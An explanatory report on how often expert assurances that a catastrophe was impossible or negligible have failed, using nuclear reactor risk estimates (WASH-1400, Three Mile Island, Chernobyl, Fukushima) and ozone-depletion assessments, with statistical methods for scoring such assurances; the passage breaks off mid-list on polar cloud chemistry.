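# Track record of expert assurances that a catastrophe could not happen

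## What counts as an expert assurance, and when has one failed?

An expert assurance is a public statement, by an expert or a body of experts, that a catastrophe is impossible or too unlikely to act on. Engineers have given such assurances about nuclear reactors, economists about banks, and health officials about food. Some AI researchers now give them about advanced AI. Governments rely heavily on these assurances. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer 2013), a sociologist's study of how nuclear risk estimates kept their credibility after the 2011 meltdowns in Japan, contrasts reactors with aircraft. Aviation authorities expect a few crashes and plan for them. Governments approve reactors, like dams and bridges, on the understanding that the chance of catastrophic failure is negligible, so they prepare little for it. When the lights went out at the Fukushima plant, the operators had to borrow flashlights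 from nearby homes to read their gauges.

Knowing how often expert assurances have failed would help people decide how far to trust the next one. Counting failures requires rules, because many assurances are vague and the people who gave them often deny afterwards that they were wrong. An assurance counts as failed here if the catastrophe it ruled out then happened, or if the later record of events would be very unlikely given the stated probability.

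### Four forms

The strongest assurance an expert can give is that a catastrophe is "impossible". Downer quotes a former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels, who held that once an accident had become "inconceivable" it was, as far as he was concerned, "impossible". This confuses what an expert can imagine with what can happen. A claim of impossibility is the easiest assurance to score, since one occurrence refutes it. Speakers often soften it to "practically impossible", which most listeners will hear as the same thing. The softened claim is fairly read as saying that the risk is too small to act on.

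Other experts give a very small probability. The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its new reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years of operation, and called the probability of a core melt "infinitesimal". In spoken remarks at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10<sup>-40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Very small probabilities can be reliable, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg concede in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that lotteries depend on ones below one in a million. But a lottery's odds follow from rules that its organisers wrote. No collider or reactor fleet will run long enough to test the figures above directly, so the listener has to trust the reasoning behind them, and most of the remaining risk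 is that this reasoning contains a mistake.

"No evidence of danger" is harder to classify. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* points out that scientists and journalists use the phrase for two nearly opposite situations. In the first, nobody has looked yet, as with early statements that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission of the new coronavirus. In the second, people have looked hard and the claim is false. Only the second use implies that the danger is improbable. The first means only that nobody knows, and it counts as an assurance only when the speaker offers it as a reason to do nothing.

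In the fourth form, experts accept that something may go wrong but promise that the damage will be contained. Reactors have containment buildings for this purpose, and analysts estimate the frequency of a large radioactive release separately from the frequency of core damage, usually putting it about ten times lower. Assurances that cores will not melt therefore need to be scored separately from assurances that containment will hold. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the core was badly damaged but little radioactivity escaped, which counts against the first kind of assurance and in favour of the second.

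### Who is speaking

An independent scientist has little to lose from an unwelcome answer. An expert employed by the interested industry may know the system better than any outsider but still have a reason to understate its risk. Areva, for example, was selling the reactor it described. Many experts fall in between, such as Mangano, who worked at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. Clients can also choose their experts, so the assurances that reach the public come disproportionately from experts willing to give them. Downer recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had overseen earlier reactor studies for the American regulator, refused in the 1970s to estimate accident probabilities from the little data then available, and lost its place as contractor for the next study.

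Officials need a category of their own because they pass on other people's advice and sometimes change it. It is therefore sensible to score scientists on the advice they gave and officials on what the public heard from them. The clearest example concerns bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") in Britain. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some public statements about the safety of beef failed to mention that the advice depended on people properly observing the precautions then in force. The public therefore heard that the disease could not pass to humans, but on 20 March 1996 the government announced that it probably had. Officials may also remove doubt as a matter of policy. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidelines on risk communication, quoted by Downer, that advised staff to avoid phrases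 such as "I cannot guarantee".

A deliberate lie is a different failure from an honest error because it shows what the speaker wanted others to believe, not how well sincere experts judge risk. The remedies differ too, since better models do not cure dishonesty. In May 1983 a KGB officer wrote in an internal memorandum that Chernobyl and two other Soviet plants were the most dangerous, because nobody could realistically fit a protective shell around reactors of their type (Samoylov, 1983). An official who had read that memorandum and then called those plants safe would have been lying, while an engineer who said the same without having seen it might have been honestly mistaken.

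Intent to deceive is usually hard to establish. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the British government had not lied but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake, according to a summary by the Health Foundation, a British health charity. Words can mislead without anyone lying. FWi's *Safe beef did not mean zero risk* (1998) reports that Sir Kenneth Calman, the former chief medical officer, told the inquiry he had used "safe" to mean a negligible risk, as one might call a driver safe without expecting that driver never to have an accident. In another paper on public accounts of nuclear disaster, Downer advises those who allege deception to acknowledge how ambiguous technical knowledge can be. Lies should therefore be counted separately, and a case should count as a lie only if documents establish what the speaker knew. Otherwise it counts as an error.

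### Where the small numbers come from

Engineers usually derive their accident figures by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that estimates accident probability by combining the failure rates of parts and people along listed accident sequences. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Multiplying along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding up every branch that ends in core damage gives the total. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and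 that emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The tree then has two branches:

| Initiating event | Emergency cooling | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks (1 in 1,000) | Works (99 in 100) | Safe recovery | 99 in 100,000 |
| Pipe breaks (1 in 1,000) | Fails (1 in 100) | Core damage | 1 in 100,000 |

The bottom figure holds only if the pipe and the cooling system fail independently and the list of initiating events is complete. An earthquake that struck once in 10,000 years and both broke the pipe and wrecked the emergency cooling would cause core damage ten times as often as the whole tree above. Analysts do look for such common causes, but they can include only the ones they think of. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, list several things the method generally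 leaves out, including deliberate human acts, trouble spreading from a neighbouring reactor and a poor safety culture at the plant. Each is an omitted pathway, a way for the catastrophe to happen that the experts' analysis did not include.

### When an event refutes a probability

Suppose an operator puts the chance of a catastrophe at its plant at 1 in 100,000 a year, a critic puts it at 1 in 100, and the catastrophe happens in the first year. The accident is consistent with both figures, though the plant would have been very unlucky if the operator was right. But it was 1,000 times as probable on the critic's figure (0.01 against 0.00001). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. The philosopher Ian Hacking termed this principle the law of likelihood, and *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) restates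 it.

A ratio of 1,000 is large by any published standard. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, compares several: the statistician Richard Royall considered 32 to be strong evidence, and Harold Jeffreys called anything above 100 decisive. How far it should move a particular listener depends on where that listener began. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the event = likelihood ratio × odds before the event.

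Someone who trusted the operator over the critic by 99 to 1 before the accident would favour the critic by 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1, after it. The probability that the operator's figure is right would then be about 9 percent. Someone who had trusted the operator by 10,000 to 1 would still favour the operator by 10 to 1, but such trust would need very good grounds. Downer illustrates this with a coin that lands heads a thousand times in a row. The coin could still be fair, but any earlier proof of its fairness would have to be exceptionally convincing.

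Quiet years count as well, and they can reverse the verdict. The next table gives the chance of exactly one accident over different periods.

| Years of operation | If the risk is 1 in 100 a year | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 to 1 for the critic |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | 370 to 1 for the critic |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 1% | 23 to 1 for the operator |

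Both parties look wrong in the last row. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 a year, that record would have had a 37 percent chance of occurring, far higher than either figure.

An assurance should be judged over the operating years of every plant it covered, not only the one that had the accident. Sornette and colleagues put the history of nuclear power at 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even if every reactor met the standard of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core-damage accident over that span would be roughly 10 to 14 percent, so a single accident would be only mild evidence against the standard. Several independent accidents would be stronger evidence. Two independent first-year accidents at separate plants would raise the ratio from 1,000 to a million, but accidents at two reactors flooded by the same tsunami are closer to a single piece of evidence. Sornette and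 colleagues therefore give accident totals that count the three Fukushima meltdowns as one event and totals that count them as three.

A workable rule, using Royall's benchmark, is that a numerical assurance has failed when the whole record is at least 32 times as probable on a rival figure as on the assured one. The rival figure must be one that someone could have defended beforehand, because anyone can invent a figure after an accident that fits it better. An assurance that an event is impossible fails if the event happens once. Dudbridge describes Royall's example of an urn that may hold only black balls: each black ball drawn adds support for that hypothesis, and a single white one removes all of it.

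### Calibration, base rates and reference classes

Experts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance should happen. For rare catastrophes, nobody can check this case by case, but pooling many assurances helps. If 50 separate assurances each put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected number of failures would be 0.05. If those estimates were accurate, the probability of two or more failures would be only about 1 in 800, so that many failures would suggest that the experts as a group were overconfident, even if nobody could say which of the other assurances were unsound.

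The share of assurances that fail is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome across similar cases. It depends on the reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and people can choose that set to suit themselves. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, notes that some experts regard every reactor as unique, so each new accident happens at a plant supposedly unlike the last. On that view, no accident could count against any other plant. Western officials similarly called Chernobyl a Soviet accident and not a nuclear one. After Fukushima, commentators blamed an old design and lax Japanese regulation, although 23 American plants used the same type of reactor and American authorities had approved it repeatedly. The opposite mistake is to include every confident remark by any expert. A defensible class groups assurances by how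 the experts reached them, such as from long experience or from an untested model, and its limits are set before anyone looks at the outcomes. Even then, a selection effect may distort the count, since failures are easier to remember than successes.

### The hard cases

Some catastrophes have a cause that the assurance did not address. A 1983 statement in the IAEA Bulletin described a serious loss of coolant as "practically impossible" in one type of Soviet reactor. The Chernobyl reactor was of that type, but it exploded from a different cause. An assurance that ruled out an outcome, such as a large release of radiation, has failed if that outcome occurs, whatever the cause. If the assurance ruled out only one cause, a catastrophe with another cause does not refute it, and the mistake was made by whoever treated it as a general promise of safety.

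The defence that an event was "beyond design basis" is similar but weaker. A plant's design basis is the set of conditions that its designers and assessors assume it will meet, including the highest flood. The American Nuclear Society suggested in 2011 that Fukushima could be considered a "success", given that its designers had never considered a natural disaster on that scale. Downer replies that this may excuse the engineers who built to the specification, but not the assessment, because choosing the right flood height is part of assessing the risk. He makes a similar argument about operator error: people sometimes break rules, and an analysis that ignores this is as faulty as one that miscounts earthquakes. This report counts both kinds of case as failures, unless the assurance publicly stated a condition, such as the observance of certain precautions, and somebody then broke it. If experts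 later correct a flawed analysis, the original assurance still counts as a failure, and the corrected one is scored separately.

A catastrophe may also not happen because people heeded the warnings. Suppose experts call a chemical harmless, a government bans it anyway, and no harm follows. The chemical may have been harmless, or the ban may have prevented the harm. The assurance therefore counts as untested, rather than as a success or a failure, unless there is separate evidence of what would have happened without the ban, such as data from a country that kept using the chemical. The same evidence is needed to call the warning a false alarm, which means a warning of a catastrophe that would not have happened even without preventive action.

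Finally, investigators may never agree on what caused a catastrophe. If some trace an epidemic to a laboratory and others to an animal market, it is unclear whether an assurance that the laboratory was safe has failed. Failures should then be counted both with and without the disputed case, to show whether the conclusion depends on it.

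## Were reactor accidents as rare as engineers said?

Reactors make a good first test because engineers put numbers on their assurances early, and operators have since run enough reactors to check some of those numbers. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, based the first estimate of the probability on a poll of experts. It put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

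### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission ordered a calculation of the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the project, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their work in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its document number. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants.

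The team drew event trees for two American plants, one of each main type. Each tree needed the chance that a safety system would fail, but too few of these systems had failed for anyone to measure it, so the team built a fault tree for each system. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as emergency pumps that deliver no water, and works backwards to the combinations of stuck valves, broken pumps, maintenance mistakes and operator errors that could cause it. The team could then calculate the chance of failure from the records for individual parts, which were much more plentiful. Adding up all the accident sequences, the team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 plants that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

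Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The most likely kind would kill nobody and cost the public less than $1 million. The team put the chance that any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people in a given year at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre.

Operating experience provided only a weak check on these figures. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, from which the team inferred a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was 20 times lower than that limit, and the difference was based on event and fault trees and a general argument that large accidents are rarer than small ones.

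The team conceded that it could not prove its list of accident sequences complete, but thought it unlikely that a missing one would change the total much. Its treatment of flooding shows how a sequence could be left out. The main report has more than a page on the chance that a broken turbine would hurl metal through a reactor wall, but only three sentences on tidal waves and hurricane surges. The team reasoned that high water posed "negligible risks" because coastal plants must accommodate the largest waves "that can be expected". This is circular because it assumes that designers can correctly predict the largest wave.

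The team warned against applying its results to more than 100 plants or beyond the following five to ten years, mainly because it expected newer plants to be safer.

### The Lewis review

When the study came out, the NRC praised it as "soundly based". Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote that the method was sound but poorly executed. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study's team had handled failures with a common cause badly, which would make the figure too low. But it had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant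 in Alabama in 1975, which would make the figure too high.

The reviewers were certain that the team had understated its uncertainty. The team had allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction. The reviewers thought the true range was wider but could not say by how much. They also doubted the team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, the interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were. Lewis agreed that this was exactly the position.

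Defenders of the study disputed the first point more than the second. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's numbers were most likely too high by a factor of about 12, and could not be too low by as much as a factor of 4. It also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So even analysts who thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen had estimated agreed that his team had been overconfident.

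On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commissioners said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. They still wanted staff to use PRA more, for example to compare designs, but not to base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

### Three Mile Island

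On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and a large part of the core melted.

Rasmussen's team deserves credit for finding a real weakness. It had concluded that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed substantially to the risk, and its list of failures included relief valves that stick open. The NRC published the analysis but was slow to act on it. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the agency's researchers nor its regulators had adjusted their priorities to match the findings.

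The accident counts against the figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year but does not refute it. The team limited the figure to 100 plants and ten years, or at most 1,000 reactor-years. Over that span it implied about a 5 percent chance of at least one melt. A critic in 1975 could have defended 1 in 1,000, the bound that the team drew from experience. A single melt in 1,000 reactor-years is about eight times as probable on the critic's figure as on the study's. That is well below the ratio of 32 needed to call a numerical assurance failed. The later American record somewhat supports the study's figure. The country's reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a second core melt, and one melt in 4,000 is about twice as probable on the study's figure as on the critic's.

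### Chernobyl

Soviet engineers drew confidence from the design of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl. It had more than 1,000 separate cooling circuits, so a break in one would drain only a small part of the water. On this basis, B. A. Semenov wrote in *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983) that a serious loss of coolant was "practically impossible". He presented the article as his personal view, but he headed the department of nuclear energy and safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and had worked at the first Soviet nuclear power plant.

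Samoilov, the KGB officer who called Chernobyl one of the most dangerous Soviet plants that May, disagreed with Semenov about this danger. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983) warned that a main circulation pipe could break as its metal aged and that the coolant could then escape in 10 to 25 seconds. He wrote that specialists had calculated that such a break at the Leningrad plant, which also had RBMK reactors, would contaminate the city, much of the surrounding region and part of Finland. Readers of the IAEA's magazine could not weigh this warning against Semenov's assurance because the memorandum was secret.

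On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in a way that neither man described. The operators were running a test at low power, where the RBMK was unstable because the nuclear reaction sped up instead of slowing down when water in the core turned to steam. Power surged within seconds. Engineers elsewhere had known of this kind of hazard for decades. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, cites a presentation on the lessons of past accidents by Jukka Laaksonen, an executive at a Russian reactor exporter. Laaksonen said the rule that a rise in power must always tend to damp the reaction came from the loss of control of an experimental reactor in Idaho.

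Semenov's assurance was therefore never put to the test. Samoilov had the wrong cause too, but his ranking held up better, because a missing protective shell matters whatever starts the accident. (It is unclear whether any shell would have withstood that explosion.)

The Chernobyl accident provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of WASH-1400, because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, which use water both to cool the core and to sustain the reaction. Chernobyl's RBMK reactor used graphite to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could continue, and even accelerate, as the water boiled away.

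### Fukushima

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types that Rasmussen's team had examined. Under a 1990 Japanese design guideline, engineers did not have to plan for a long loss of all alternating-current power, because crews could be expected to restore it. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the regulator told operators that they could disregard a total blackout because it was unlikely, then asked them to write the justification for doing so. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence.

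From 2006 both the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. They also knew that a wave higher than the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had estimated could disable the seawater pumps and damage the cores. The regulator kept no record of its evaluations and told the public nothing.

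TEPCO defended its inaction with two conflicting arguments. It said that a large tsunami was improbable, relying on a calculation that the commission judged biased. It also said that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to serve as a basis for tsunami defences. If so, they were also too uncertain to justify going without a sea wall.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami that followed reached about 14 metres above sea level at the reactor buildings, which stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea, and wrecked emergency generators, pumps and wiring. Three cores melted and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

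TEPCO attributed the damage to the tsunami alone. The National Diet of Japan's commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small leak in Unit 1, where nobody could yet inspect the pipes. If it did, the case against TEPCO is stronger, because the company had known the plant needed reinforcing against earthquakes. It had postponed a full seismic review from 2009 to 2016 and had reinforced none of the three reactors that melted.

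Chernobyl and Fukushima both followed pathways that experts had omitted, but the omissions differed. Neither Soviet document mentioned a possible power surge. More imaginative analysts might help in a case like that, but they would have done little at Fukushima, where the responsible people had discussed the danger for five years and still left it out of their preparations.

### The predictions against the record

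In the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011, Sornette and colleagues count three core-damage accidents, or five if each melted reactor at Fukushima counts separately. Probabilistic risk assessments for existing American-type reactors usually put the chance of core damage between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even the highest rate in that range would mean only about one accident over that period.

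The Poisson distribution shows how surprising the actual number is. If accidents strike independently at a constant average rate, and *m* is the number expected over some period, then

chance of exactly *k* accidents = *m*<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−m</sup> / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. At the WASH-1400 rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number over 15,000 reactor-years is 15,000 / 20,000 = 0.75. The chances of none, one and two accidents are then 47, 35 and 13 percent. That leaves about 4 percent for three or more. The table repeats the sum for other rates.

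| Core-damage rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
| 1 in 3,704 | 4.05 | 77% | 38% |

The last rate comes from *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016), which analysed past core melts. It used lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the IAEA publishes no full list.

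Three is a better count than five here because the formula assumes that accidents are independent. At Fukushima, a single earthquake and tsunami struck every reactor on the site. An explosion at Unit 1 then interrupted recovery work at nearby units, and hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed through a ventilation system into Unit 4, where it exploded. The two additional meltdowns still matter for estimates of harm, since three damaged cores can release more radioactivity than one.

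If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the record does not refute a rate of 1 in 20,000. A fair alternative is 1 in 5,000, roughly the worst case that Science Applications, Inc. allowed in defending the study. Exactly three accidents are about seven times as probable at 1 in 5,000 as at 1 in 20,000, which is moderate evidence that the lower rate was too optimistic. Counting Fukushima as three independent accidents, for a total of five, would raise the ratio to more than 100, enough to conclude that the assurance failed. An assurance that the world's reactors as a whole met 1 in 100,000 fails with either total, since even three accidents are more than 400 times as probable at 1 in 5,000.

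This tests the world's reactors rather than the plants that Rasmussen's team studied. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years would produce at least two in 15,000 reactor-years about 17 percent of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because some of those years belong to other designs. The count could also be higher, since it leaves out some smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as the one at the Fermi 1 breeder reactor near Detroit in 1966.

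Assurances about containment were less accurate. Sornette and colleagues take 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as a cautious PRA figure for a large early release of radioactivity. At that rate, the expected number of such releases over the period is about 0.1, and the chance of two or more is about 1 percent. Chernobyl and Fukushima both produced large releases, although Chernobyl again weakens the comparison because the figure comes from reactors with proper containment buildings, which Chernobyl lacked.

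Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that three accidents are a small sample, so they also compared the costs in a database of 99 nuclear incidents with the curve that Rasmussen's team had drawn for property damage. Accidents costing more than $1 billion appeared about 100 times as often as the curve implied. This result deserves less weight than its size suggests, because the database includes lost production, whereas Rasmussen's team left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity. At Three Mile Island, where little radioactivity escaped, those excluded costs made up most of the total. The database also covers nuclear facilities other than power reactors.

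Reactors may have become safer since. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette enlarged the database to 174 accidents, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* reports that costly accidents per reactor became much less frequent from the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. The typical accident also cost less after Three Mile Island, but the most extreme ones became worse. Fukushima accounts for almost 60 percent of the damage in the database. Their 2015 model gave a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. That forecast is fragile because it depends so heavily on one event, but a forecast that left Fukushima out would be fragile too.

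Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience, depending on which list they used, and warned that more than one core melt could occur within a decade. No power reactor melted in the ten years after Fukushima. This is only mildly encouraging, because the world ran roughly 4,000 reactor-years in that decade, and at their rate of one melt per 3,704 reactor-years, there was about a one-in-three chance of no melt.

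### The engineers' reply

Many risk analysts think that comparing probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates with the accident record misunderstands what PRA is for. In *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014), George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, distinguished PRA from statistics that count past accidents across whole plants. He had assigned NRC staff to answer critics who said, after Fukushima, that PRAs gave much lower accident rates than the world record did and had failed to predict the accident. The resulting paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), describes PRA as a tool that supports decisions without settling them. Regulators use it, for example, when an operator asks to keep a piece of safety equipment out of service for longer.

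Much of this is right. A world average combines old and new reactors of several designs on very different sites, and an inland operator can learn little about its own risk from the flooding of a Japanese coastal plant. Engineers can use fault trees, but not an accident count, to find which pump needs a backup. The best evidence for the method is that analysts used it to identify the danger of small leaks before Three Mile Island. An error that affects two designs equally may also cancel out when an engineer compares them, even if it makes the estimate for each badly wrong.

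But the reply does not make the small numbers sound assurances. If the figures for every plant were accurate, together they would predict the number of accidents in the world, so a persistent excess of accidents would mean that some figures were too low. Wheatley and his co-authors report PRA specialists' explanation that most assessments cover only part of the risk, often just normal operation and faults that begin inside the plant. A figure for part of the risk is a poor answer to someone who asks how likely an accident is.

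Sornette and colleagues note that licensing authorities accept the industry's accident estimates after review, and that these estimates sometimes enter political decisions and public debate. Under the instructions that Hendrie sent to Congress in 1979, NRC staff comparing nuclear risks with other risks had to mention how hard it is to place high confidence in estimates "well below the values set by experience". The observed rate, based on three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. Areva's estimate for its new reactor, 1 in 1.6 million, is about 300 times lower. Better engineering may well account for a good part of that difference, but no operating record yet shows how much.

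## Why did ozone assessments miss the Antarctic hole?

Reactor engineers could at least compare their figures with thousands of reactor-years of operation. The scientists who assessed the threat to the ozone layer in the 1970s had no past cases to count, so they relied on computer models of the chemistry. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. It makes up only about three parts per million of the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 9 to 30 miles up, but it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

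### The warning of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foams. They react with almost nothing, which made them safe to handle but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down. In 1974 F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where they would go. The molecules drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

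Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. Rowland and Molina warned that CFCs could eventually destroy 20 to 30 percent of the ozone layer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986), although another passage in the article implies that their first figure was lower.

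The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Introducing Rowland and Molina's lecture *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2001), Karim Ahmed recalled that spray cans had once used more than two-thirds of the world's CFCs. But by the early 1980s, demand for refrigerators and air conditioners had pushed CFC production up again.

### Estimates that rose and then fell

Over eight years, panels of the US National Academy of Sciences gave the government four different estimates of how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if people kept using CFCs.

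| Year of report | Estimated eventual global loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates fell after 1979 because chemists were measuring reaction rates more accurately, and most of the new rates happened to imply smaller losses. But the figure had more than doubled in three years and then dropped by at least three-quarters in five, so it was unlikely to be final. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, noted that a British government report had already called such estimates doubtful.

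The small total was also the difference between two larger numbers. Donald Wuebbles, a modeller at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, calculated one scenario in which ozone fell by 30 percent in the upper stratosphere and rose by 10 percent lower down, for a net loss of 2 percent. Those figures fit together if the upper region holds about 30 percent of the ozone:

(0.3 × 30%) − (0.7 × 10%) = 9% − 7% = 2%

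If the gain lower down were only 5 percent, the net loss would be 5.5 percent, almost three times as much. A modest mistake about the lower stratosphere could therefore greatly change the estimate. The academy's 1984 panel knew that this region was poorly understood and wanted research on it to have "very high priority".

The academy's 1982 panel cautioned that the models might omit important substances and that there could be "surprises", and the academy never told the public that the danger was zero. Others cited the falling numbers as reassurance. A March 1984 editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, *Ozone less endangered*, quoted the panel's caution but still argued that the United States had banned CFC sprays more out of fear than foresight. Two years later, Wuebbles told the Los Angeles Times that the press and the public had been lulled into "a false sense of security".

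### The loss over Halley

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley had been falling steeply every spring. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* puts the loss at 40 percent by October 1984, while UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* puts it at about a third. The figures probably differ because they are based on different months and years.

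Either figure was far outside what scientists expected. The consensus had been that ozone would fall by about 1 percent a decade globally, with the first signs appearing about 40 kilometres up (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). Over Antarctica the worst losses came much lower, in the part of the stratosphere where Wuebbles's scenario had ozone increasing. In October 1992 and 1993, more than 99 percent of the ozone disappeared in places between 14 and 19 kilometres up.

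Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, traced the mistake partly to how people had used the models. Recent assessments had relied on one-dimensional models, which simulate a single column of air, for a latitude of 30 degrees north, where there is no polar winter. Readers then took the results as estimates for the whole world.

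The three scientists suspected chlorine because the winds over Antarctica had not changed, and they thought extreme cold made the air there unusually sensitive to it. They were right on both points but had not yet found the main reaction.

### Chemistry on cloud particles

In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the reaction took place on the surfaces of cloud particles. The process has four steps:

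1. Over most of the world, most of the chlorine from CFCs ends up in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO<sub>2</sub>). Neither attacks ozone, and as gases they barely react with each other.
2. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica. The air becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere, which is normally too dry for them.
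3. On the surfaces of the cloud particles the two compounds react quickly: HCl + ClONO<sub>2</sub> → Cl<sub>2</sub> + HNO<sub>3</sub>. The nitric acid (HNO<sub>3</sub>) tends to stay in the particles. This leaves less nitrogen in the air to bind the chlorine again.
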